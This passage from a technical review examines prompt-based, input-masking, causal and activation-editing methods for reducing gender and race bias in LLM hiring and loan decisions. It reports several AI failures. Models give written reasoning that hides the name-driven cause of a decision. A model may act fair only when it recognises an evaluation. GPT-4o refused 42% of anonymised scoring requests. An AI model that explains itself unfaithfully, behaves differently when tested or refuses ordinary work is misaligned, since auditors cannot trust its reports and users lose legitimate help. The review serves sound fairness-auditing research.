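This doesn't prove that the models stopped reasoning. The prompt presents the neutral answer as a fact, so a model that reasons correctly from it will often reach the same conclusion. The neutral answer also presumably reflects the model's own knowledge. A better test would insert the opposite answer. If the model followed it nearly as often, the prompt would be determining the decision, with little influence from the model's knowledge.

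*DeCAP* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2025), a related method, adds a neutral statement to each BBQ question, along with an instruction that depends on whether the question seems ambiguous. Unlike the neutral text in DDP, the statement gives impartial guidance related to the question, not the model's answer to a neutral version of it. Averaged over eight models, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 50.4% with the statement alone, and to 69.1% with the instruction alone. These results give some indirect evidence that neutral text that doesn't settle the question helps much less than DDP's neutral answer helped GPT-4, although the two studies used different models and different kinds of BBQ item.

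If the final answer mostly repeats the neutral one, a user could skip the last step and use the neutral answer directly. For Type I items, this would have worked better in all four models:

| Model | Mean accuracy (%), neutral answer alone | Mean accuracy (%), DDP | Gap (points), neutral answer alone | Gap (points), DDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
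| Claude 2 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

The gap is close to zero by design, since the "he" and "she" versions of a question become the same neutral question. Asking the original question afterwards only gave the pronoun a chance to affect the decision. The same is true of the yes-or-no decisions. A loan case, for example, has one neutral version, so every applicant described in it would get the same decision.

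Li and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they suggest training models on the principle that an unbiased answer should match the neutral answer. If that principle holds for a task, the user already has the unbiased answer after the first query.

Using the neutral answer alone works if the attribute is irrelevant to the decision, the rewriting preserves all relevant evidence, and the user can translate the answer back, for example from "Person X" to "the well-dressed friend". Type II items fail the second condition. Claude 2 answered 95.6% of the original questions correctly but only 86.4% of the neutral ones, probably because the rewriting removed the grammatical clue.

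DDP could in principle recover that loss, because its last step includes the original sentence. GPT-3.5 recovered part of it, with 93.3% accuracy under DDP and 89.8% on the neutral questions. Claude 2's accuracy under DDP was 83.8%, lower than with either question alone.

Anchoring is most dangerous in cases like these, where the original question contains information the model needs. A neutral question about a zolpidem dose would leave out the patient's sex, so the model might recommend the higher dose. If the next prompt presented that dose as a fact, the model would have to reject it after reading that the patient is a woman. It is safer to ask the neutral and original questions separately, so that neither answer influences the other, and have a clinician review any case where the answers differ.

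## Changing the input instead of instructing the model

A neutral question can work better than an instruction because it leaves out the social attribute. Employers can likewise anonymise whole applications by deleting or masking names and other identifying details before the model processes the text. In a causal graph, this cuts a pathway at its start, since a name that isn't in the text can't affect the score.

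Two other methods also need only black-box access. Front-door adjustment combines many samples of the model's written reasoning in a formula meant to cancel out hidden bias. Causally Fair Generation uses a statistical model to choose the facts about a person and the language model only to write the text.

### Masking names in Japanese applications

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared masking the name with giving the model a written instruction. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 60 real US résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, in the standard Japanese format. They used each résumé to apply for a high-status job (finance manager or doctor) and a low-status one (secretary or nurse). Each résumé appeared under 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato.

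Five models scored every application from 1 to 10 in three conditions, which took 43,200 requests:

- The name was visible.
- The name was visible, and an instruction in Japanese told the model to disregard name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements.
- A program that detects personal details replaced the name with a placeholder.

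| Condition | Women's advantage in the overall score (points) |
|---|---|
| Name visible, five models | 0.162 |
| Name visible, with the instruction, five models | 0.137 |
| Name visible, without GPT-4o | 0.139 |
| Name masked, without GPT-4o | 0.004 |

The bias fell only slightly with the instruction, and the drop could easily be due to chance. It fell somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but rose in Llama 3.3 70B, which had shown no significant bias without the instruction. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording, so another might work better.

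Masking the name was bound to remove the gap, because without it the man's and the woman's applications are the same text. Any remaining difference is noise. Even with randomness in word choice turned off, the models gave identical applications different scores in a surprising 17% of pairs. An employer who swaps one name once and sees a different score therefore has very little evidence of bias.

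Masking names hardly changed the men's scores, which suggests that the models had been giving women a small bonus rather than penalising men. If so, an employer who started masking names would slightly lower women's scores and leave men's almost unchanged.

GPT-4o is missing from the masked results because it refused 42% of those requests. Hoffstedde and colleagues think the placeholder, which marked the applicant as a private person, conflicted with the model's safety filter. A plainer label such as "the applicant" might avoid this, but they didn't try one.

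They conclude that gender reaches the models mainly through the name. This is true of their applications, in which nothing else differed between men and women. But on a real application, the photograph on the standard Japanese résumé can also reveal gender, and so can work history, because Japanese companies have long steered women into clerical careers with few promotions. Masking the name would leave both cues in place.

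### What an anonymised résumé still reveals

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about ethnicity and gender can survive anonymisation. They collected 100 job advertisements in Singapore, generated a nameless résumé for each, and added lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One set, for a Malay man, lists English and Malay, the martial art silat, and crowd control during Friday prayers at a mosque.

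They wrote five such sets for each of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. With the plain version, this made 41 résumés per job, all with the same qualifications, and 4,100 in total.

When asked directly, the models identified the groups almost perfectly. Tan and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and reward a model both for finding the members of a group and for not assigning others to it. The scores were 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for gender. They then removed the lines step by step and repeated the test with Gemini 3 Flash:

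| Lines in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages alone are enough to reveal ethnicity in these résumés, but deleting them might not hide it. In this test, Tan and colleagues always removed the languages last, so the results don't show whether the model could have recognised a Malay applicant from the mosque alone.

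A model that can identify a group doesn't necessarily use that information, so Tan and colleagues also had 18 models make hiring decisions. In one task, a model chose between a résumé with the added lines and the plain version, with the two presented in both orders. In the other, it scored every résumé separately, and the researchers recorded how often each group had a résumé with the top score for the job.

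Chinese men ranked highest in both tasks. Indian candidates ranked lowest in the direct choice, and Malay women ranked lowest in the scoring. On average, the highest- and lowest-ranked groups differed by 6.5 percentage points in how often they were picked in the direct choice, and by 6.3 points in how often they reached the top score.

Tan and colleagues also asked the models to explain each decision in two or three sentences before giving it. The average gap rose to 7.2 points in both tasks, but the gap narrowed in 9 of the 18 models for the direct choice and in 8 for the scoring. Asking for a rationale therefore didn't reliably help, though the evidence that it does harm is weak.

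The lines are deliberate stereotypes, and real résumés usually contain subtler cues. Tan and colleagues warn that their results show how models can react to strong cues, not how often real applicants face discrimination.

Some of the lines may also be relevant to the job. Tan and colleagues excluded advertisements that required a particular language and treated languages as irrelevant to the rest. But about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so an employer might value Mandarin in a job serving customers even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. When only the stated language differed, the Chinese version won most often in all four models tested. This could reflect ethnic bias or Mandarin's usefulness in the job.

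Languages can therefore be a job-relevant mediator (B) and a proxy (R) at the same time, and deleting them removes both pathways. An employer who keeps deleting cues will eventually delete qualifications too. It may be easier to choose what to keep, for example by copying the required skills, degrees and years of experience into a form and showing the model only that. Gender would still affect decisions through experience, as the business-necessity defence allows, but the form would omit hobbies, photographs and addresses.

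### Front-door adjustment

Anonymisation requires the employer to know which cues to remove. Front-door adjustment, a formula from Judea Pearl's work on causality, is for cases where the source of the bias is unknown. Suppose a hidden factor U influences both a cause and its outcome, so that comparing outcomes across different values of the cause gives a wrong estimate of its effect. An analyst can still work out the effect if the cause acts on the outcome only through a mediator that the analyst can observe.

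*Causal Prompting* applies this to language models. The cause is the prompt Q, the mediator is the reasoning C that the model writes before answering, and the outcome is the answer Y. The hidden factor U stands for whatever misleading associations the model picked up in training. The formula is:

P(y | do(q)) = Σc P(c | q) Σq′ P(y | c, q′) P(q′)

P(c | q) is the probability that prompt q leads to reasoning c. The inner sum is the probability that this reasoning leads to answer y, averaged over all prompts q′, weighted by how common each one is. The averaging is meant to remove U's influence by breaking the link between the particular prompt and the answer.

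Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, set out the conditions under which the formula is correct. In terms of prompts and reasoning, they are:

- The prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning.
- Nothing hidden influences both the prompt and the reasoning.
- Once the prompt is fixed, nothing hidden influences both the reasoning and the answer.

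Suppose there are two equally common prompts, and the model's reasoning is either favourable or unfavourable to an applicant:

| | Favourable reasoning | "Yes" after favourable reasoning | "Yes" after unfavourable reasoning | "Yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Prompt 2 | 40% | 70% | 30% | 46% |

Averaged over the two prompts, favourable reasoning leads to "yes" 80% of the time and unfavourable reasoning 40% of the time. The adjusted figures are 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% for prompt 1 and 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56% for prompt 2. The adjustment shrinks the gap between the prompts from 36 to 16 points. Under the formula, the other 20 points are due to U.

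### From the formula to a prompting method

Nobody can list every possible piece of reasoning or every possible prompt, so Zhang and colleagues, who developed Causal Prompting, approximate the formula in five steps:

1. The model writes 40 different pieces of reasoning about the question.
2. A smaller language model sorts them into eight clusters by similarity. The piece nearest the centre represents its cluster, and the cluster's share of the 40 pieces estimates P(c | q).
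3. For each of the eight pieces, a program searches a set of solved examples for incorrect reasoning that resembles it. It puts these examples, with their corrections, into a new prompt along with the original question.
4. The model improves the piece of reasoning and answers the question, ten times for each piece. The share of each answer estimates the inner sum.
5. The program multiplies the two shares, adds up the results for each answer, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

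For example, a cluster with 10 of the 40 pieces has a weight of 0.25. If it leads to "yes" in six of ten answers, it adds 0.15 to the total for "yes". The whole procedure takes 120 responses per question.

The 2026 successor by Li, Xu and colleagues takes less compute. It replaces full reasoning with brief notes, generating nine sets of notes, grouping them into four clusters and then generating three answers per cluster, for 21 responses in total. It also has a second formula for questions that come with supporting documents, and a classifier that selects the formula.

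Both methods aim to reduce errors in general. Zhang and colleagues tested Causal Prompting on mathematics, questions that require several facts, and language tasks such as identifying the sentiment of a review. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was 88.0% with Causal Prompting, compared with 82.4% for a majority vote over 40 answers. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.7% on reviews altered to mislead the model, but fell from 80.6% to 79.8% on the original reviews.

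Li, Xu and colleagues used similar tasks and added questions that require common sense. On the school mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, they report 79.7% accuracy for their method and 69.7% for their version of Causal Prompting. But Zhang and colleagues reported 88.0% for Causal Prompting with an older Llama model of the same size. The comparison evidently depends on how each team set up the method and the test, so it doesn't establish that the successor is more accurate.

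Neither team tested hiring, healthcare or any social attribute, and both used small or old models. The case for using front-door adjustment against social bias therefore depends on whether the method's conditions hold.

### Does the written reasoning carry the whole effect?

The condition that the prompt acts only through the written reasoning is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues themselves explain that a model's answer does not always follow from the reasoning it writes, and they give this as a reason for including U in their graph. If the prompt can change the answer without changing the reasoning, it affects the answer through a pathway that bypasses C, which the formula doesn't allow.

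In Wong's test with headache patients, for example, ZIP codes changed Gemini's referrals although its answers never mentioned them.

In the numerical example, suppose prompt 1 is a résumé under a man's name and prompt 2 is the same résumé under a woman's name. An auditor chose the names, so nothing hidden influences which name appears, and the whole 36-point gap is an effect of the name. The formula would give only 16 points, leaving out the 20 points that arise because the model is more likely to say "yes" to the man after the same reasoning. If the model wrote identical reasoning for both names and still answered differently, the formula would give an effect of zero.

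This also casts doubt on the hidden common cause, U, because training shapes how a model responds to a prompt but not what a user types. U makes more sense as a description of the training text, in which some questions and answers may occur together for reasons unrelated to the facts. But the formula would then need probabilities from that text, which users with only black-box access don't have.

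The formula could still be useful as a decision rule, even where it measures causal effects incorrectly. The inner sum is the same for every prompt, so a name could affect the adjusted answer only through the written reasoning. The 20 points would disappear from the decisions, and the remaining 16 would come from differences in reasoning that an auditor could read.

Neither method does this averaging, however. In Causal Prompting, the final prompt still contains the original question, so the model would see the applicant's name when it gave its answer. The solved examples stand in for the average over other prompts. Li, Xu and colleagues drop the average explicitly, on the grounds that the question is fixed. What remains of their basic formula is:

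Σc P(c | q) P(y | c, q) = P(y | q)

This is the unadjusted probability of the answer, which is 82% for prompt 1. The gains in accuracy must come from other parts of the method, such as the additional answers and the solved examples.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's reasoning may also introduce new bias, and that hidden factors may influence it. They expect the variety of the eight clusters to limit these effects. Variety would help if only a few clusters contained the bias, but not if the model associated women with clerical work in all eight.

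Causal Prompting is a poor fit for screening applicants for two reasons. To save computation, it adjusts an answer only if the model's first answers disagree by more than a chosen amount. If a model rejects a qualified woman 40 times out of 40, its answers don't disagree, so the method would normally accept the rejection. Adjusting every answer isn't a good alternative, because it sharply reduced accuracy on the language tasks. Zhang and colleagues explain that the solved examples pair opposite labels, which can lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. Yes-or-no hiring decisions also have opposite labels, so they could have the same problem.

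The method also needs examples with correct answers. These are easy to find for mathematics problems, but in hiring, someone would first have to decide which past decisions were right.

Before relying on a model's written reasoning, an auditor can test it with black-box access. The auditor collects the reasoning the model wrote for a résumé under one name, pastes it into a prompt with the same résumé under another name, and asks only for the decision. If the decisions still depend on the name over many trials, some of the name's effect bypasses the written reasoning.

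### Causally Fair Generation

Okanović and colleagues change the input more radically. Their method is for generating text about people, and the language model no longer decides what is true of them. In their example, an analyst needs fictional applicants to test an employment service and asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman, including her education, employment status and salary. A language model left to itself might give her a lower salary than it would give a man. Causally Fair Generation handles the request in five steps:

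1. **Analyse the request.** A language model lists the attributes that the user has supplied (sex and age) and those that the user wants generated (education, employment and salary).
2. **Model the population.** A program uses survey data to estimate how the requested attributes depend on the supplied ones.
3. **Obtain a causal graph.** The program takes a graph from a library, or a language model proposes one.
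4. **Remove effects.** The user decides whether to remove direct, indirect or spurious effects, and which pathways to keep as business necessities. The program then adjusts the population data.
5. **Write the text.** The program draws one set of values from the adjusted data and puts them into the prompt as fixed facts. The language model writes the story, and the program asks again if the story gets a value wrong.

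The adjustment in step 4 preserves ranks. Suppose the user wants to remove the direct effect of sex on salary, with men as the reference group. A woman who earns more than 70% of otherwise similar women then receives the salary that exceeds those of 70% of otherwise similar men.

The method's guarantee applies when the user removes every effect that runs from the social attribute to the generated attributes. Write G for all the generated attributes together and a* for the reference group. For every value a of the social attribute:

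P_adjusted(g | a, z) = P(g | a*, z)

A fictional woman of 40 therefore has the same chances of each education, job and salary as a man of 40 in the population. This guarantee holds only between people with the same background variables Z. If the analyst requests mostly young women and older men, the men's average salary can still be higher, because age affects salary.

The guarantee also holds in the other direction. If the user supplies a person's age, education, job and salary and asks for the person's sex, the answer depends only on age, so a high salary no longer makes "male" more likely.

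Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four open-weight language models, using data from three US surveys (on drug use, health and employment) and an artificial population with known causal effects. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, also read all the finished stories and recorded each person's attributes. With all effects removed, the average gap between groups fell from 6.6 to 0.5 percentage points for final outcomes such as diabetes, and from 8.7 to 0.6 points for intermediate ones such as obesity.

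The 95% confidence intervals for the overall gap included zero in all 20 comparisons, which covered five outcomes with each of the four models. The small averages suggest that little of the gap was left, though this doesn't prove that it was gone. The comparisons are also closer to five tests of the statistical method, each repeated with four models, than to 20 independent tests, because the language models were mostly copying. The values in their stories matched the ones the program had chosen at least 98.7% of the time.

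In a separate test, Okanović and colleagues tried to reproduce the gaps in the population without removing anything. When they gave Llama 3 8B the correct percentages and let it choose the values, its gaps for final outcomes were off by 12.4 points on average. When the program chose the values, the error was 0.6 points. Giving the model accurate information was therefore less effective than having the program choose. The researchers didn't test an instruction to be fair, so the study doesn't show how the method compares with a debiasing prompt.

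Keeping some pathways makes the results harder to interpret. In the artificial population, the researchers allowed sex to affect salary through education and removed all other effects. The gap between men and women in the share earning less than $50,000 fell from 9.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Some of the remaining gap comes from education, as intended, but the totals don't show whether an unwanted effect also remained.

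### Population data, the graph and the model's judgement

Causally Fair Generation needs data on the right population. A 2023 US survey is a poor basis for fictional applicants in Japan, and may be a poor one for applicants to a particular US employer. The method also needs a credible causal graph, because which neighbourhood differences it removes depends on whether ZIP code is classed as a background variable or a mediator. Okanović and colleagues recommend that experts check graphs generated by a language model. Their program handles all background variables together, so a user can't remove the association between sex and region while keeping the one between sex and age.

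The guarantee doesn't cover the wording, so a story could give a woman the same degree and salary as a man and still call her supportive and him ambitious. The tests would miss this because they recorded only categories such as education and income.

A more basic limit is that the method replaces the model's choice of values but does not change its judgement. When an employer screens real applicants, their education and experience are already known, and only the decision is missing. Causally Fair Generation could sample a decision from adjusted records of past decisions, but the language model would then write up a result that a statistical model had produced, without assessing the applicant.

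Even then, an applicant's education may already reflect the effect of gender, so the full guarantee would require the program to replace it with the education the applicant would have had as a member of the reference group. An employer can't make up a degree for a real applicant, although an analyst can do so for a fictional one.

The method is better suited to creating test cases for an audit. An auditor could generate a pool of applicants in which gender affects only education, and have a separate model score them. That model might still prefer one name to another, and the auditor would know which differences in qualifications to expect between the groups.

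## What black-box debiasing cannot achieve or verify

A debiasing prompt that works in a short test may fail once an employer adds ordinary details about the job. Even when the prompt keeps working, no one can tell from the outputs what happened inside the model. Researchers with access to the model's activations can learn more, though their methods also have limits.

### Realistic details bring back the gap

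Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used 111 real résumés from information technology. They gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked a model whether to interview the candidate. They tested three closed models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four with published weights (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3). Every prompt included one of four instructions:

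- A reminder that discrimination is illegal.
- Tamkin and colleagues' warning that discrimination in either direction would have legal consequences.
- A request to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements.
- Three paragraphs on fair hiring, which tell the model not to favour any group.

In the simplest version of the test, gaps in interview rates averaged close to zero across the four instructions, as in earlier studies. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral's gap grew from about 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. The three closed models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only "yes" or "no".

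Asking the closed models for a sentence or two of reasoning removed these gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The largest average gap was 12 points, and some combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

Meta's careers page mentions people from all backgrounds, so Karvonen and Marks suspected that this language caused the preference. They deleted the language, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

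Part of the change may come from the models becoming more selective. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% with the realistic details, and when a model accepts nearly everyone, there is little room for a gap. If Mistral's preference had been equally strong in log-odds in both settings, an 11-point gap at 40% would have been about 5 points at 87%. The measured gap was only about 2 points, so selectivity explains only some of the difference. Since every prompt contained an instruction, the experiment doesn't show how large the gaps would have been without one.

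In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, to suggest that a candidate was Black, and Georgetown and Emory to suggest that a candidate was White. The open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The colleges may also differ in prestige, and Morehouse is a men's college, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

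Gerszberg and colleagues tested two other prompts on models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. One asked the model to explain each answer, and the other told it to uphold the company's values of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them recommended lower pay for women.

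Neither prompt consistently reduced these differences, and the diversity statement sometimes increased them. When pronouns signalled gender, GPT-3.5's hiring decisions showed no significant gender difference without the statement (p = 0.26) but a highly significant one with it (p < 10⁻⁸⁶). Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate.

Gerszberg and colleagues measure bias as 1 minus the p-value, which is a poor way to compare prompts. P-values of 0.04 and 10⁻⁸⁷ both give a bias close to 1, although the second reflects a far larger difference at the same sample size. Their conclusion still agrees with Sivakumar and colleagues, who found no prompt that consistently stopped bias transfer across models.

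### What a finite test can establish

Suppose an auditor swaps the name on 1,000 randomly chosen résumés and no decision changes. With 95% confidence, the model would change its decision for at most 0.3% of such résumés. This limit applies only to résumés and prompts like the ones in the sample. If the auditor left out the company description, the limit doesn't cover prompts that include one. Karvonen and Marks's results show how much including a company description can matter.

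Choosing test cases more carefully can reduce the number of queries an audit needs in some situations. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method that estimates disparities in detecting hate speech and guessing people's professions with about a tenth as many queries as ordinary sampling. It uses a second model as a stand-in for the audited one, and works best when the two are similar. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites a proof that no black-box strategy can beat random sampling if the class of possible models is flexible enough. The two results are compatible because the proof allows for models whose behaviour on one case doesn't help predict their behaviour on another.

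*Fairness Auditing* also considers companies that manipulate a model after an audit. It derives a lower bound on the disparity that could then arise. This bound depends on how many queries the auditor could make and how much the groups differ in size.

Random variation can hide bias too. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) added one line to each of 572 CVs, giving either a name or the candidate's gender, ethnicity or region of origin, and had models score the CVs for jobs in 11 occupations. The added line had no significant effect on scores or ranks with either GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol.

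But these models were also inconsistent when the CVs stayed the same. Ul Haq and colleagues had the models score the original CVs seven times and identified the five candidates with the highest average score for each job. In a typical run, 30% of these candidates were missing from Luna's top five, and 18% from Sol's. JEV, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, was much more stable. It showed several significant effects, all below 0.4 points out of 100.

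Luna's estimated effects were about as large as JEV's. By a rough calculation, Luna's random variation alone could hide an average difference of up to half a point. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore say that their results don't certify any model as fair. They did not test anti-bias prompts.

Karvonen and Marks also point out that if a model recognises that it is being evaluated, its behaviour can't show whether it is unbiased or only complying for the test.

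### Identical outputs from different routes

Even unlimited testing could not show whether a model uses a particular internal value to calculate its scores. For example, suppose two models score applicants from 0 to 100, and each contains an internal value g that is 1 when the résumé contains the word "women's" and 0 otherwise. Model 1 subtracts points when g is 1, while Model 2 ignores g and subtracts the same number of points for the word itself.

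| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for the score | 70 − 5g | 70, minus 5 if "women's" appears |
| Captain of the chess club | 70 | 70 |
| Captain of the women's chess club | 65 | 65 |
| Captain of the women's chess club, with g set to 0 inside the model | 70 | 65 |

The two models' scores match on every possible résumé, so no input can distinguish them. Only someone who can change g inside the models can tell that the first infers gender and uses it, while the second reacts to a word.

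*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a similar result for networks in which a router sends each input to one of several specialised parts, called experts. In one network, the experts compute the answer. In the other, they contribute nothing, and a part that every input passes through computes it instead. Both networks give the same answers and their routers make the same choices, but if a researcher forces the router to pick a different expert, only the first network's answer changes.

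For an applicant, the two models in the table are equally unfair. A black-box auditor can establish that the word "women's" lowers the score by five points, which may be all an employer needs to know before rejecting the model. The internal route matters for explaining the disparity, repairing the model, or predicting what further training will do to it.

It also matters because real audits cover only some inputs. A model that infers gender will probably also respond to a woman's first name, while a model that reacts to one word won't. Trying several cues can give an auditor evidence for one explanation over the other. But a third model might react separately to each of those cues without any general representation of gender, and it would look like the first model until the auditor tried a cue it didn't react to.

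If a gap disappears after a debiasing prompt, we also can't tell from the outputs whether the prompt stopped the model from using gender or only offset gender's effect, so we can't use them to confirm that Li and colleagues' PPC variable equaled 1.

### Written reasoning that omits the attribute

A model's own explanation may not reveal how a social attribute affected its decision. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations from models with significant race or gender gaps, both by keyword and by having GPT-4o read them, and found none that mentioned race or gender.

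They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In one setting, it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed its decision, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

One of these résumés listed about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, Claude called the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, Claude cited an outdated résumé format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies, and recommended rejection. This pair alone proves little, because a model can give different answers to identical requests. The evidence that names mattered is the consistent gap across all the résumés. The example shows how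 reasonable each explanation can look by itself.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that models don't mention. Their method needs only black-box access:

1. A language model reads 30 cases and suggests attributes that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of each test case, one with more of the attribute and one with less.
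3. A program tests whether decisions change significantly more often in one direction than in the other.
4. Another language model checks whether the written reasoning cites the attribute. If it does so in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed, the program discards the attribute.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to hiring, loans and university admissions with seven models. They found unmentioned effects of about 2 to 6 percentage points. The effects involving gender or race all favoured women or minority groups. They also found effects that few auditors would have thought to test, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications. When Claude Sonnet 4 assessed loans, applicants from minority religions had a 3.7-point advantage, but religion was cited in the reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, the model's reasoning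 described the same level of debt as a serious obstacle for one applicant and as acceptable for the other.

Researchers tested the program by instructing a model to apply certain biases secretly. It detected 85% of them, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no hidden bias. The program also can't find an attribute that nobody suggests.

Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make its explanations more complete. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a similar model without this training. For loan decisions, the program found the same number of biases that each model's explanations didn't mention.

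One race-related attribute appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's initial answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But a mention doesn't show that the attribute affected the decision, and some of Grok's answers included an applicant's background only to describe it as irrelevant. An auditor still has to change the attribute to see whether it affects the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that even then, black-box analysis isn't enough to identify the exact causal pathway.

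### Causal graphs that models write

*BiasCause* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked four models from 2024 to answer 1,788 questions and support each answer with a causal graph, which is more precise than an explanation in prose. Another model classified the graphs. A graph counts as biased if it contains a path from a social attribute to an outcome, such as intelligence or access to education, that should not depend on that attribute. It counts as mistaken if any of its arrows is factually wrong.

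| Type of question | Number | Example | Correct answers, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites a stereotype | 800 | Who is more likely to care for elderly parents? | 3.1–13.8% |
| Has a factual answer about a group | 400 | Who mainly worked in early textile mills? | 92.1–94.0% |
| Gives only a person's name | 588 | Which job would you recommend to Edward? | 0.0–14.7% |

When answering the name questions, models often inferred gender or race from the name and then applied a stereotype. When they avoided bias on the first type of question, they refused to answer, gave an answer that didn't name a group, or added enough context to make a claim about a group factual.

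The low scores partly reflect how the answers were graded. Women provide more elder care than men in many countries, so a model that answers "women" may be reporting a statistic. Xie and colleagues count that answer as wrong unless it includes suitable context. A model could score badly on such questions and still treat individual applicants equally.

Asking a model for a graph to explain its answer can also change the answer. Without the graph, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the first type of question rose from 3.1% to 30.0%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 13.8% to 27.1%. Xie and colleagues consider the format's effect limited, but for Claude it was larger than any difference between the models in the main test.

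They also tested whether Gemma made up its graphs after choosing an answer. When it had to draw the graph first, it gave its original answer on 65 of 72 questions. The order made little difference, but a model could settle on an answer before writing anything in either condition.

Xie and colleagues call the graphs "self-endorsed" reasoning, meaning the reasoning a model generates to support its answer, and don't claim that they describe its internal computation. A test of this kind can show whether a model will generate arguments for a stereotype as a causal claim, or whether it can distinguish a historical fact from a generalisation. An auditor could also compare the graph with a name-swap test. If the graph has no path from gender to the hiring decision but swapping the name changes that decision, the graph is wrong about what influences the model's output.

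### Editing the activations

Someone who has a model's weights can change its internal representation of gender or race directly. Karvonen and Marks did this with a method called affine concept editing. For gender, it works as follows at each layer of the model:

1. Run the model on texts about men and texts about women, and average its activations for each group. Call the averages m₁ and m₀. Karvonen and Marks used short invented cases from Tamkin and colleagues' dataset, not the résumés.
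2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each component by its standard deviation σ, so that components with naturally large values don't dominate: d = (m₁ − m₀) / σ.
3. Scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u = d / |d|.
4. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction: b = (m₁·u + m₀·u) / 2.
5. Whenever the model processes a new text, move every activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

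For example, if the averages for men and women lie at 6 and 2 along u, the midpoint is 4. Activations at 5.5 and 1.8 would both move to 4, and their components at right angles to u would stay the same. Moving every activation to 0 would be simpler, but it badly damaged the Gemma-3 models in early trials.

Unlike a prompt, this edit sets a variable inside the model. It is an intervention in Pearl's sense, but on the model's representation of gender rather than the applicant's gender.

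With the edit, the gaps in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even with company descriptions and strict selection. The edit also reduced the gaps in the college test, although Karvonen and Marks had found the race direction from other texts. This reduction is better evidence that the models inferred race from the colleges than the output gaps alone are.

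The edit also had side effects. The table shows each model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of candidates it selected for an interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU accuracy (%), before → after | Interview rate (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 → 75.2 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 → 76.2 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
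| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 → 69.5 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't explain the result for Gemma-3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. The largest gap between groups in their main comparison of these models is 11 points. If the groups are equal in size, raising the lower group's rate to match the higher one's increases the overall rate by only 5.5 points. The edit must have changed the model's judgement of candidates more generally, and neither MMLU nor the interview rate measures whether the additional interviews went to qualified people.

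### Perceived competence inside the model

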